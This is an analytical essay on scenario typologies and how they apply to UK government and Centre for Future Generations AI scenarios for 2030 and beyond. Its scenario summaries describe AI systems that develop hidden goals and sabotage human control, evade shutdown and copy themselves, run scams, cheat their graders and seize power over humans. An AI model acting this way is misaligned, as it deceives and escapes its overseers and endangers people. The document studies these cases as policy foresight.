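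In 2005 Raskin compared the GSG's scenarios with five other well-known studies, and other researchers later matched further sets to these. Hunt and colleagues collected these matches and added scenarios that had similar "descriptors and core values". They concluded that scenarios that looked very different kept converging on the same six classes, so their project could adopt the GSG's scenarios.

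The article acknowledges that some of this convergence comes from shared origins. Members of the GSG helped write the UN Environment Programme's scenarios, and an African set borrowed directly from four of the GSG's narratives. The article also doesn't show how the other 290 or so scenarios would have been classified. It makes a good case that the six classes are convenient for environmental research, but a much weaker one that they cover everything people have imagined.

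### The nearly empty class

The clearest pattern in the results is the neglect of Breakdown. It has three entries in the main table, compared with 32 under Market Forces, 29 under Policy Reform, 24 under Fortress World, 19 under New Sustainability Paradigm and 18 under Eco-Communalism. One of the three is A2, a scenario of a fragmented world from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also appears under Fortress World. Only "Diamonds" and "Decline to Disaster" appear under Breakdown alone.

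A later collection shows the same pattern. *Value archetypes in future scenarios* (Harmáčková, Eisenack and colleagues, 2025) compared 257 scenarios from peer-reviewed studies about nature and human well-being with seven conventional classes. Breakdown, inequality and regional competition appeared less often than the other four classes, which were business as usual, economic optimism and two kinds of sustainability.

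Hunt and colleagues give two reasons for the neglect of Breakdown. The first is that it may be the world "we would least like to consider possible". Dator said much the same about his clients. The second is that researchers can't test much in a world that is already too far gone. This is a better reason, at least for their project, because nobody can usefully test a water-saving scheme in a city with no working water supply.

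They also argue that a breakdown could begin at any time in any of the other worlds, and give the Los Angeles riots of the 1990s and the British riots of 2011 as possible examples. But in the GSG's Breakdown, governments and markets disintegrate, perhaps for many decades, and a riot that the police put down within days is hardly a small version of that. If a breakdown could follow from any of the other worlds, that seems a reason to keep the class.

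In the end they recommend working with four classes: Market Forces, Policy Reform, New Sustainability Paradigm and Fortress World. The GSG had calculated figures for these four, and an audience can easily follow only about four scenarios. Fortress World counts as a collapse under Dator's typology, so the shorter list would still include one, but it would leave out a collapse in which nobody remains in charge.

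The "too far gone" argument fails for AI scenarios, because a government might want a scenario of an AI catastrophe in order to ask which earlier decisions could have prevented it, even if no policy would work afterwards. Even the GSG's full list of six classes also has no obvious class for human extinction, since in Breakdown the population shrinks and society may eventually recover.

Breakdown may be slightly less neglected than it appears from the count. Hunt and colleagues put a British government scenario called "Tribal Trading" under Eco-Communalism, though in it the global economy is severely damaged, infrastructure is falling apart, communities fight over resources, and lawlessness is widespread. People do live locally and travel by bike and horse, but this is far from the equitable, peaceful villages the GSG describes. A stricter coder could have moved the scenario to Breakdown.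 Even with a handful of such moves, Breakdown would still be far behind the other five classes.

### A typology with no technological transformation

Another problem with using the GSG's typology on AI scenarios is that it has no class for technological transformation. An earlier and broader count shows that such a class would have been useful even for environmental scenarios. Morita and colleagues grouped 124 scenarios from 1980 to 1999 for a 2001 IPCC report. Hunt and colleagues reproduce a version with four groups, whose numbers add up to 118.

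| Group | What it contains | Number | GSG match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current trends | 12 with no significant change, 14 with high growth, 5 with a shift of economic power to Asia, 9 that put the economy above everything else | 40 | Market Forces, Policy Reform |
| Sustainable development | 21 in which growth becomes fairer and cleaner, 16 in which people deliberately consume less | 37 | New Sustainability Paradigm, Eco-Communalism |
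| Pessimistic | 5 with a collapse of human society, 9 with hostile regional blocs, 4 with chaos, 2 with an economic crash and a cautious regime afterwards | 20 | Fortress World, Breakdown |
| High-tech optimist | 16 in which information technology makes society more individualistic, diverse and innovative, 5 in which technology solves most problems | 21 | None |

More than one in six of these scenarios had no match among the GSG's classes. Not all 21 would be transformations in Dator's sense, since a society can become more innovative and still be recognisably the same. But some environmental writers did imagine such transformations. Hardin Tibbs, whose "family tree" of scenarios Hunt and colleagues also reproduce, included a future in which "life is downloaded to silicon".

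Hunt and colleagues considered a technology class but decided it was "perhaps not required". They argue that technology is part of every scenario, and that the interesting difference is what makes people adopt it. In Policy Reform, for example, regulation imposes efficient technology on people who haven't changed their habits. In New Sustainability Paradigm, people adopt it because they want to use less. This makes sense for research on water and housing, where the relevant technology is things like better taps and insulation, which can be placed on a single scale from less to more efficient.

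AI might change who does the work and who makes the decisions, and a scale of efficiency can't describe those changes. Suppose a scenario in which AI systems do nearly all work and the old economy disappears. A coder using the GSG's classes would probably choose Market Forces if companies owned the systems and Policy Reform if governments directed them. If the systems ruled over humans, the coder might settle for Fortress World, with machines as the elite. In each case the tally would show who was in control but not how much had changed.

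The reverse case is worse, because a set could pass the check for missing scenarios by having one in each of the GSG's six classes, even if AI were an ordinary office tool in all of them. The check can only reveal an empty class if the typology includes that class. Dator's typology is therefore the better choice for AI, even though far more environmental scenarios have been sorted with the GSG's.

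### What the biodiversity assessments learned

The most systematic use of scenario classes in policy advice comes from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that has assessed the state of biodiversity since 2012. Its experts summarised existing scenarios for four regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe and Central Asia) and sorted the scenarios into established classes to compare the regions.

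Sitas, Harmáčková and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the usefulness of scenario archetypes in science-policy processes*, asked 30 of the experts how well this had worked, and analysed the assessments and workshop notes. The experts found the classes helpful for summarising many studies and for explaining the main messages to the people who would use them. But they thought the sorting was subjective and oversimplified the scenarios, and that classes that worked at one scale did not necessarily work at another. They also worried that it hid local context and new kinds of story.

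The survey measured what people who did the sorting thought of it, not whether it improved any decision. Some respondents became co-authors of the article, although the lead authors did the analysis and say they kept personal opinions out of it. Still, the complaint about new kinds of story deserves attention because it comes from people with an interest in defending the method. If the coder forces an unusual scenario into a familiar class, the check for missing scenarios will hide the kind of scenario it should find, which is another reason to keep an "other" class.

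Harmáčková and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion from the scenarios themselves. They recorded which values each of their 257 scenarios expressed, such as whether people valued nature for itself or for profit, and looked for recurring combinations. Five combinations covered all but 14 scenarios. The conventional classes put sustainable futures into two groups, one global and one regional, but these futures expressed four combinations of values. The researchers warn that the conventional classes may therefore be misleading, and recommend combining them with classes derived from the scenarios.

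They also checked whether the content of a scenario depended on who had helped to write it. Their measure, called lift, compares how often two features occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Experts and academics helped to design 32% of the scenarios. If one kind of scenario made up 25% of the collection, then by chance 8% of all scenarios would be of that kind and involve experts. If the actual figure were 4%, the lift (the actual figure divided by the expected one) would be 0.5. In the real data, experts took part less often than chance would predict in scenarios that valued nature for itself and for its benefits to society, while governments and communities took part more often. This suggests that when a class is empty, it's worth looking at who wrote the set. It doesn't prove that experts push such futures aside, because one group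 usually writes a whole set of scenarios with different values.

### Rules for coding a scenario

Coders should classify a scenario by its narrative, not its title. Hunt and colleagues put most scenarios called "Business as usual" under Market Forces. They put one from south-east England under Policy Reform because business as usual there included strict planning controls and more recycling. The GSG had dropped "business as usual" as a name for Market Forces, a scenario that describes the United States better than it describes many other countries.

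The narrative also has to show why something happens. In New Sustainability Paradigm, people might choose to use only 80 litres of water a day. The poor majority in Fortress World might use the same amount because they can't get more. A coder who looked only at consumption would put both societies in one class, although Dator would call the first discipline and the second collapse.

Sorting also requires choosing the level at which to code a scenario. Hunt and colleagues note that Britain as a whole might fit Policy Reform while a single county, or even a single street, fits a different scenario. For AI scenarios, a sensible default is to code society as a whole, as Dator does, and to note the AI sector separately where it differs.

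The code also needs a date. According to the GSG, Fortress World could end in an uprising and turn into Breakdown, and Eco-Communalism could grow out of the recovery, so one storyline could pass through three classes in a century. The simplest rule is to use the last date the authors describe in any detail. If a scenario set's detailed account stops in 2030 but the set also sketches several possible endings for later decades, the situation in 2030 and the endings need separate codes.

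Even with a date, a label can refer either to the path or to where it ends. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) ran into this problem in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, when they wrote ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years to help astronomers imagine what signs of technology another planet might show. They began with two possible economies (scarcity or plenty), four political systems and two kinds of social structure, which gave 16 combinations. Only three were consistent. They labelled these "discipline/collapse", "growth/collapse" and "transformation", after Dator's classes, then combined the three with different kinds of technology to get the ten scenarios.

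The finished scenarios often don't match the labels of the outlines they came from:

| Scenario | Label of its outline | Society after 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Brother is Watching | Discipline/collapse | An autocrat rations resources; 30 billion people, growth of 0.12% a year |
| Living with the Land | Growth/collapse | 400 million people live with simple tools; no growth |
| Ouroboros | Growth/collapse | Oligarchs rule between repeated collapses; now in a third phase of growth |
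| Restoration | Transformation | After a catastrophic collapse, 4 billion people repair nature with simple technology; no growth |
| Deus Ex Machina | Transformation | A sentient AI civilisation spreads through the solar system; growth of 0.98% a year |

Haqq-Misra and colleagues chose the label "growth/collapse" to show that both happen at some point in the 1,000 years. It describes the path but not much about the final society, which might be a village culture or an oligarchy with bunkers on the Moon. "Transformation" covers an even wider range. Restoration looks like discipline if coded by its ending, because people have chosen to live within nature's limits. Dator's own examples suggest coding the ending, which is the better rule for checking coverage. The path is still worth noting, because a reader looking for catastrophes may be interested in a disciplined society that has lived through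 one.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues also reduce Dator's classes to the shape of a line: upward for growth, downward for collapse, level for discipline and broken for transformation. This is easy to apply, but it would classify every stagnant society as disciplined, including those that ran out of ideas. For AI scenarios, it would put a deliberate pause and a technical dead end in the same class.

Listing one scenario under two generic futures can also hide a gap. Hunt and colleagues list a scenario called Technogarden under both Policy Reform and Fortress World. It comes from the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study, and describes a world of green technology and open markets. The link to Fortress World seems to come from a similar scenario for New Zealand, in which an elite keeps the benefits and most people have no land. Yet the New Zealand scenario is listed only under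 Policy Reform.

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment set has four scenarios, and Hunt and colleagues gave two of them double labels:

- Global Orchestration: Market Forces and New Sustainability Paradigm
- Technogarden: Policy Reform and Fortress World
- Order from Strength: Fortress World
- Adapting Mosaic: Eco-Communalism

If both labels count, the set covers all four recommended classes. If each scenario may have only one label, at least one of the four classes must be empty, because Adapting Mosaic belongs to none of them and only three scenarios remain. Double labels are fine for describing a scenario, and Harmáčková and colleagues deliberately used overlapping classes for that purpose. For checking coverage, each scenario should have one main label. A second label can be recorded, but it shouldn't count as filling an otherwise empty class.

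The last rule is to use a second coder. Raskin matched the IPCC's A2 with Breakdown, while other researchers matched it with Fortress World, although all of them knew the material well. Harmáčková and colleagues describe a good procedure. Their coders worked from a list of detailed questions, and each first coded the same training scenarios alone. They then compared results, discussed the differences and repeated the exercise until they applied the questions in the same way.

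No published study seems to have sorted sets of AI scenarios into Dator's four classes, so the codes for AI scenarios from here on are new, and no second coder has checked them. A partial substitute for a second coder is to try the other plausible code for each disputed scenario and see whether a gap opens or closes. If the gaps stay the same, readers can disagree about the scenario's code and still agree about what the set leaves out.

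## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which is the office of the British government's chief scientific adviser, has published two sets of five AI scenarios for 2030. Officials prepared the first set in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, and the office published it in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026. Departments test their policies against these scenarios, and the office wants the new set to become a shared baseline for thinking about AI across government. If the new set leaves out a class of future, many departments could leave it out of their plans too.

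### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The method resembles a 2×2 matrix with more dimensions. For the 2023 set, officials consulted more than 70 experts and listed 27 factors that were important and uncertain. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": what AI systems can do, who owns and has access to them, how safe they are, how much people use them, and how far countries cooperate. For each uncertainty, they defined two extreme outcomes for 2030. Access, for example, could be mostly limited to big technology companies or open to many small developers. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

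The officials then compared every pair of outcomes and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, a method called morphological analysis. The experts thought, for instance, that very capable AI fit best with control by big companies, because such AI would need a lot of data and computing power. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted to choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. The officials wrote a full narrative for each, with a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

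For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science kept the five uncertainties with small changes and made the effect of AI on jobs a sixth. Crossing six uncertainties would have given 64 combinations, but the office doesn't report doing this. It rewrote the old scenarios with new evidence, merged two of them, added a new one, and grouped the results by how fast AI improves:

- In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress has slowed by 2030, and AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks.
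- In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress has continued, and AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks.
- In Take-Off, progress has accelerated, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

This is close to the "three bears" pattern that Dator rejects, with a small, a medium and a large amount of progress. But scenarios with equally capable AI still differ a good deal. Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe AI in nearly identical terms, yet in Slow Burn few businesses benefit much from it, while in Open Frontier cheap models that anyone can download spread quickly, and criminals and hostile states exploit them.

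### Coding the 2026 scenarios

The codes in the table describe society in 2030, the last year the narratives cover in detail. Each narrative also has a short outlook to 2040, which needs a separate code. The scenarios are global but concentrate on Britain, so "society" mostly means British society.

| Scenario | Passage that decides the code | Code for 2030 | Other plausible code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
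| Slow Burn | A fall in the AI market slows growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession | Continued growth | Other (stagnation) |
| Open Frontier | AI brings considerable productivity gains and economic growth | Continued growth | None |
| Augmented Growth | AI restores the growth rates of the early 2000s, and unemployment stays stable | Continued growth | Discipline, but only weakly |
| Transformation Economy | Unemployment reaches recession levels, but people still depend on wages and welfare | Continued growth | Transformation |
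| Take-Off | Most people can no longer contribute through cognitive work, and an AI system that resists human control runs critical systems | Transformation | Continued growth |

In Slow Burn, neither AI capability nor society comes to a halt, although the scenario is easy to mistake for stagnation. Progress in AI slows after 2028 because computing power, good data and current designs all hit limits, and falling AI valuations drag down the wider economy. But by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and the market has mostly recovered. The Government Office for Science also assumes that AI raises growth modestly.

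Open Frontier includes some alarming events, such as rogue AI systems that have evaded shutdown, accumulated resources and coordinated vast numbers of copies. A coder looking for collapse might label the scenario on that basis alone, but a society can suffer many cyberattacks without breaking down. In this scenario, most people who lose their jobs find new ones, the AI market settles down after a crash, and the economy grows.

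Augmented Growth is the clearest case of continued growth in the set, though it also has the strongest limits on AI. After dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards and on red lines that keep humans involved in most military uses. Under the Houston classes, the scenario would count as new equilibrium. The limits are there to make growth safer rather than to restrain it, so the scenario isn't discipline in Dator's sense. The office expects the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

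### Transformation Economy and Take-Off

In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee from 2029. Large companies can operate with very few staff, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, often with lower pay. The shock is severe, but Dator's transformation class requires a fundamentally different system to replace the present one. People still work for wages or look for work, the state still taxes labour and pays welfare, and populist parties still campaign against AI. The Government Office for Science compares the concentration of wealth to early industrialisation, which suggests a familiar kind of upheaval.

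In the outlook to 2040, displaced workers may move into care, hospitality and construction, leaving a small, wealthy elite and a majority in insecure, badly paid jobs. This would be an unpleasant version of the present system. Alternatively, machines may take over physical work by then, and society may need a new "social contract" because people could no longer earn a living by working. That would be a transformation, but it would happen after the period the narrative describes in detail.

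Continued growth is an awkward label too, because Britain hardly benefits from AI in this scenario. The office writes both that AI reduces economic growth and that unemployment cancels out almost all the growth AI would have brought, which are slightly different claims. But recession is still only a threat in 2030, and Dator's class doesn't require most people to do well.

Take-Off is easier to code as a transformation. AI systems have taken over AI research and rapidly improved themselves, and they now make decades' worth of scientific discoveries in years. Humans still sign off on important decisions, but they struggle to understand the systems' recommendations and almost always approve them. The leading system developed hidden goals during training, including resisting human control. It now runs critical systems and secretly sabotages anything that might limit its autonomy. A society in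 which an AI system holds that much power is different in kind from today's, even though it still has companies, salaries and luxury goods. A stricter reader could code the scenario as continued growth, citing those features and economic growth at the rate of the post-war boom.

Take-Off doesn't reach collapse by 2030, because the economy is booming and the system hasn't yet used its power to do serious damage. In the outlook to 2040, the office warns that the system could disrupt infrastructure or misuse scientific knowledge, and that in the most extreme case this could pose an existential threat. The warning is only a few sentences long, so a department that wanted to plan for such a disaster would have to write the scenario itself.

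Four scenarios therefore count as continued growth and one, Take-Off, as transformation. If Take-Off is recoded as continued growth, all five scenarios fall into that class. If Transformation Economy is recoded as transformation instead, the split is three to two. No scenario counts as collapse or discipline under any of these codings, so those gaps don't depend on the disputed codes. The case for coding Augmented Growth as discipline is weak because it would rest on safety standards that many countries only partly follow.

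The set includes a future, Take-Off, in which people probably can't overrule the machines, though Dator's four classes don't require one. A reader who looked only at the titles would easily miss it. They would correctly count one transformation, but would attribute it to Transformation Economy and assume that Take-Off was about an economic boom.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The older set is even more uniform. For each older scenario, the table shows the situation in 2030 and the new scenario that the Government Office for Science names as its closest match, or that absorbed it.

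| 2023 scenario | Situation in 2030 | Closest 2026 scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Freely available AI agents bring new vaccines, but also severe cyberattacks | Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Productivity rises, jobs disappear and the public protests | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | New digital industries flourish alongside fraud and disinformation | Open Frontier |
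| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company claims to have built human-level AI; prosperity increases, and some experts fear a catastrophe | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | AI still makes mistakes and needs close supervision, and investors lose interest | Slow Burn |

All five scenarios are best coded as continued growth in 2030. AI Disappoints comes closest to stagnation, but only the AI industry slows. Investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing, where breakthroughs are starting, so technology as a whole keeps advancing. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge could become a transformation soon after 2030, since its narrative ends with major upheavals approaching.

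The clearest gain in 2026 was a transformation scenario, Take-Off. In the earlier report, the Government Office for Science treated "superintelligence", an AI that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every task, as a "wildcard". It considered wildcards radical outcomes that were possible but unlikely by 2030, and kept them out of the main scenarios. Take-Off describes something close to superintelligence.

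The new set also has more international cooperation. In the first round, half of the 32 combinations had high cooperation, but none of the five finished scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for it. The office had left out futures that were "largely benign or favourable" because most of the experts believed that good outcomes would require government action. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth, which scores 5 for cooperation, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

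The main scenario lost was AI Disappoints, in which AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030. The Government Office for Science now thinks that AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", which is fair with respect to capability. It cites figures from METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, showing that the best models in February 2026 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person 12 hours. AI would now have to get worse for it to struggle with multi-step tasks in 2030.

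Dropping low use as well is harder to justify. The lowest score for adoption in the 2026 set still means that people and businesses use AI regularly, and the office considers this the lowest plausible level by 2030. The set therefore excludes a society that tries AI and then largely gives it up, as the characters in *Infinite Jest* give up video calls. In 2023 the office did include a wildcard about people who opt out of AI services for the sake of freedom and personal responsibility. It also pointed out that Britain uses genetically modified crops less than other parts of the world do, partly because the public disliked them, and this is a good precedent for a society rejecting a technology that works.

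### The step that removes discipline

Neither set includes a scenario in which society deliberately limits growth or holds back AI. The scores of the scenarios that were kept suggest a reason other than the selection, which removed 27 of the 32 combinations, though neither methodology chapter lists those 27.

On the 2023 scales, a society that held AI back would have fairly weak AI, controlled by a small number of developers. The systems would be relatively safe, people wouldn't use them much, and countries would cooperate to enforce the limits. AI Disappoints scores 1 for capability, 1 for open access, 4 for safety, 2 for use and 3 for cooperation. Apart from the middling score for cooperation, these are the scores of a restrained society. Slow Burn looks similar, with 1 for capability, 4 for security and 1 for adoption, although access is more open. (Its score for access is 3 in the narrative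 and 2 in an annex, which is another reason not to code from the numbers alone.)

So a combination that could have described restraint did survive. The scores record how capable AI is but not why, so the reason for weak AI had to come from the narratives. In AI Disappoints, the reason is stubborn problems with accuracy and a shortage of good data. In Slow Burn, it is limits on computing power, data and current designs, and in Open Frontier, a conflict that interrupts the supply of chips. No narrative gives a decision to stop as the reason, so Discipline disappears at this stage.

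An annex to the 2026 report shows that this was deliberate. The Government Office for Science lists what has to be true for AI to spread widely and displace workers. One condition is that regulation, other policies such as a universal basic income, and public backlash haven't prevented it. The office adds that this is true for all scenarios, which rules out a scenario about successful restraint.

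The scale for global cooperation also makes restraint harder to describe. Even at its top end, countries compete over AI, build it into their armed forces, and agree only on shared standards. An international agreement to stop developing more powerful systems would go well beyond that.

Collapse also drops out at the writing stage, because the narratives stop just before the disaster. Take-Off ends with a hostile AI system that controls critical systems but hasn't yet done the worst damage it could. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, terrorist groups are developing biological weapons with AI's help, and it seems only a matter of time before one succeeds. Either narrative could have become a collapse scenario by continuing for another few months, with no change to its scores.

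### Whether the rule on UK policy excludes restraint

Both sets leave out new interventions by the UK government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. If a British licensing law had already made AI safe in a scenario, nobody could use that scenario to find out whether Britain needs such a law. The rule therefore excludes any limits that Britain might impose on itself.

The rule doesn't exclude limits that other countries impose, and foreign governments are active in the 2026 scenarios. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, the US government gets access to new systems before its allies do, and China has nationalised its AI industry. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries establish shared safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, so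 the Government Office for Science seems to have made an exception to its own rule in that scenario.

It could just as well have described a scenario in which the United States and China, after a serious accident in 2028, limit the computing power anyone may use to train AI and accept slower growth for the sake of safety. This would fit discipline in Dator's sense. It wouldn't require any new British policy and would give British officials plenty to think about.

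The Government Office for Science knew that some people wanted restraint. Its earlier report mentions the open letter of March 2023, in which AI experts and entrepreneurs called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also lists the pace of change among the trade-offs for policymakers, and notes that many people favour slowing down so that regulation can keep up. The report therefore presents restraint as something British policymakers might choose, but not as something other countries might do without Britain taking part.

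This may be because the rule gradually became broader than its purpose required. The Government Office for Science refers to both national and international government action when explaining why it left out favourable futures in 2023. In the 2026 report, the office writes that public distrust of AI might lead to significant government intervention, but sets this aside because "government interventions" are out of scope, without limiting the phrase to Britain. It also gives universal support for safety standards as an example of a shock that nobody expects. An agreement to hold AI back would presumably be even more surprising.

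### When purpose justifies an omission

The Government Office for Science defends its choices by saying that the scenarios are meant to stress-test policies, cover the years to 2030, and are neither predictions nor exhaustive. It recommends adding shocks to the scenarios to account for unlikely events with a large impact.

No scenario set is exhaustive, so that fact can't justify one gap rather than another. The set's purpose is a better guide. An omission seems reasonable if adding the missing class would make the set less suited to that purpose, or if its users would learn nothing from that class.

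By this standard, the office was right to leave out British restraint, which would spoil the policy tests, and a posthuman civilisation, which government departments do not need to plan for by 2030. It is less clear whether the office was right to leave out benign futures. In 2023 it argued that they would depend on the policies officials wanted to test. Three years later it added a fairly benign scenario, which surely makes the set more useful, because a policy can also fail when AI goes well.

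Restraint by other countries is harder to dismiss. The best argument for leaving it out is that Slow Burn already covers a future with weaker AI. For a hospital deciding how many receptionists to train, it hardly matters whether AI is weak because of a treaty or a data shortage. But it matters a great deal to diplomats, who would have to decide whether Britain should join the treaty, how to help enforce it, and what to do about countries that cheat. Under a treaty, somebody could start building much better systems at any time, whereas in Slow Burn nobody knows how.

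The office expects gains from AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. The Treasury should therefore also want to know what would happen if other countries decided to limit the supply of AI.

The case for including collapse is stronger. A collapse can happen quickly, so the short horizon doesn't justify leaving it out. One of the office's key findings is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm without government intervention. Its scenarios deliberately leave out British intervention, so at least one of them should show such harm happening. Shocks could fill this gap in principle, but none of the three examples in the report is a catastrophe. They are safety checks that don't work, big companies that fall behind, and safety standards that everyone supports.

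Departments can widen the gaps when they adapt the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It treated highly capable AI as a given because it wanted to know how the health system would cope. That was sensible for a single department with a specific question, and the department did extend the three scenarios to more extreme conditions. But the 2026 set already had no scenario with deliberate restraint, and the department also dropped the two in which AI progress slows.

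The office designed the scenarios for all policy areas, so its omissions are harder to justify than the health department's. An exercise about hospitals can leave out an international treaty on AI with a one-sentence explanation, but a common baseline also has to be useful to the officials who would negotiate that treaty.

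## The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios and ten endings

Each of the British scenarios follows a single storyline to 2030. *The future of AI*, a European set from the think tank Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, has five storylines that each split in two partway through, giving ten endings. It arranges the five storylines by two variables. One is the speed of progress: either AI automates AI research and quickly leads to fully autonomous systems, or progress levels off and leaves more specialised tools. The other is whether one actor dominates the development of advanced AI (centralised) or several compete (decentralised).

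Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) give the full storylines in *Advanced AI* and admit that they haven't defined either variable precisely. In the Big AI scenario, for example, five companies share the power. Both variables describe the AI industry rather than the society around it.

### How the authors chose the scenarios

The two variables are mainly a guide for readers. To build the set, the authors used a longer list of factors and the same morphological analysis as the British officials. In its methodology notes, the Centre for Future Generations reports starting with 25 "parameters" that could sway major decisions about AI policy, investment or research, although the notes list only 22. The authors kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether the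 leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

The authors then looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't make AI a security priority without it. They also ruled out a world in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. They thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though they didn't consider this world unlikely. The first British set also left out benign futures, but for a different reason.

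They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, then revised them considerably after comments from 20 experts without direct ties to the AI industry. The notes don't include the number of remaining combinations.

Two of the discarded parameters, a public backlash and a global economic crisis, matter for coverage. In the backlash, over 70% of people in the United States, Europe and China want AI progress to stop altogether. The authors treated both parameters as causes that work through others. A backlash could lead to a treaty, and a crisis could make it harder for AI companies to raise money. But a backlash is also the most obvious route to discipline, and an economic crisis is an obvious route to collapse. Treating both only as influences on AI makes sense if the aim is to explain how AI develops, but it let the authors finish the exercise without asking what society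 would be like after either.

### The five storylines

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to cheat the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investment dries up during a trade war and an American downturn, while small, cheap models spread. In 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run.

- In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains and AI shares crash, but AI remains useful and daily life improves.
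- In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and after a research collective breaks its safeguards, automated hacking overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Governments respond with new cyber defences and a ban on publishing large models, and society settles into constant vigilance.

The dates in Plateau now look wrong. In the scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the METR figures that the British officials cited for February of that year. AI progress could still stall later, so the storyline remains useful as a kind of future.

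In Big AI, agents become reliable enough for everyday office work but still need human supervision. A few American companies dominate, and the United States restricts models that anyone can download.

- In "The agent economy", Europe builds a competitive alternative. Economic growth rises modestly in many rich countries, and many office workers struggle.
- In "Silicon blackmail", the leading companies quietly divide up the market. Those still operating in the EU try to weaken its regulations by threatening to leave, and when the EU refuses, they begin to pause their services.

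In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the authorities shut it down. The accident prompts the US president to call for a pause in deployment and governments to put money into safety research. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to let their companies release more capable models to the public.

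- In "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, and a treaty lets licensed companies develop advanced AI under inspection. Global growth reaches 7% a year.
- In "Unstable pause", safety research lags behind and the ban on new releases drags on. In 2031 both governments start using powerful research agents in secret facilities.

In Arms race, the United States and China bring their leading AI companies into secret state projects. China steals American models but falls behind again. It proposes a pause in military AI, which the United States rejects because neither side could verify it.

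- In "Hot war", China invades Taiwan, and largely automated forces fight across the western Pacific.
- In "Multipolar world", China blockades Taiwan and a nuclear standoff follows. The two countries pause some military AI programmes, outside auditors monitor data centres, and governments severely restrict commercial AI.

Take-off has the fastest progress. AI systems take over AI research, and by 2030 they run entire organisations while human leaders approve their recommendations.

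- In "The cognitive revolution", the systems bring abundance, and most countries introduce a universal basic income. In 2032 humanity decides to slow down and consider what kind of future it wants.
- In "Loss of control", the systems seize power and build a successor with goals of its own. By 2196 it has spread to hundreds of star systems, and the remaining 220 million humans live in comfortable enclaves that they aren't allowed to leave.

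### "A bright winter" at two levels

"A bright winter" gets a different code depending on whether the coder describes the AI sector or society as a whole.

For the AI sector, the evidence points to collapse. Share prices plunge, funding rounds fail, and start-ups close or turn to consulting. According to the Centre for Future Generations' notes on its projections, nobody trains a new large-scale model in 2028. The system of ever-larger training runs that the industry was organised around has broken down.

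For society as a whole, the same ending looks like continued growth. Doctors use AI in diagnosis and learn to check its advice. Coding assistants and research tools each have tens of millions of users, and most people have time to adapt. Cybercrime has risen, but large companies and essential services can defend themselves. No part of society breaks down, nobody decides to limit growth, and the basic system stays the same.

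Both codes are somewhat uncertain. Investors cautiously return during 2028, and new start-ups appear with more practical products, so a coder who looked only at early 2029 might see an industry recovering from a bad year. Özcan and colleagues compare the crash to the dot-com bust, which did not end the internet industry. Collapse still seems the better code for the sector, because the more modest industry that emerges no longer pursues the old one's main project. It is unclear from the ending whether the wider economy recovers from the earlier downturn. If the economy doesn't recover, the right code for society might be "other", for stagnation.

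### Coding the scenarios and then the endings

The table applies the same two levels to the whole set. It gives a code for each scenario at the point where its storyline splits, which falls between early 2027 and early 2030, and a code for each ending at its last date.

| Scenario, with society's code at the split | Ending | Society at the end | Other plausible code for society | AI sector at the end |
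| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau: continued growth | A bright winter | Continued growth | Other (stagnation of society) | Collapse |
| Plateau: continued growth | Decentralised mayhem | Continued growth | Collapse, but only weakly | Continued growth |
| Big AI: continued growth | The agent economy | Continued growth | None | Continued growth |
| Big AI: continued growth | Silicon blackmail | Continued growth | Collapse, in Europe only | Continued growth |
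| Diplomacy: continued growth | Licensed utopia | Continued growth | Transformation | Continued growth |
| Diplomacy: continued growth | Unstable pause | Continued growth | Discipline | Discipline |
| Arms race: continued growth | Hot war | Collapse | Other (outcome of the war unknown) | Collapse |
| Arms race: continued growth | Multipolar world | Discipline | Collapse | Discipline |
| Take-off: transformation | The cognitive revolution | Transformation | Discipline | Transformation |
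| Take-off: transformation | Loss of control | Transformation | Collapse | Transformation |

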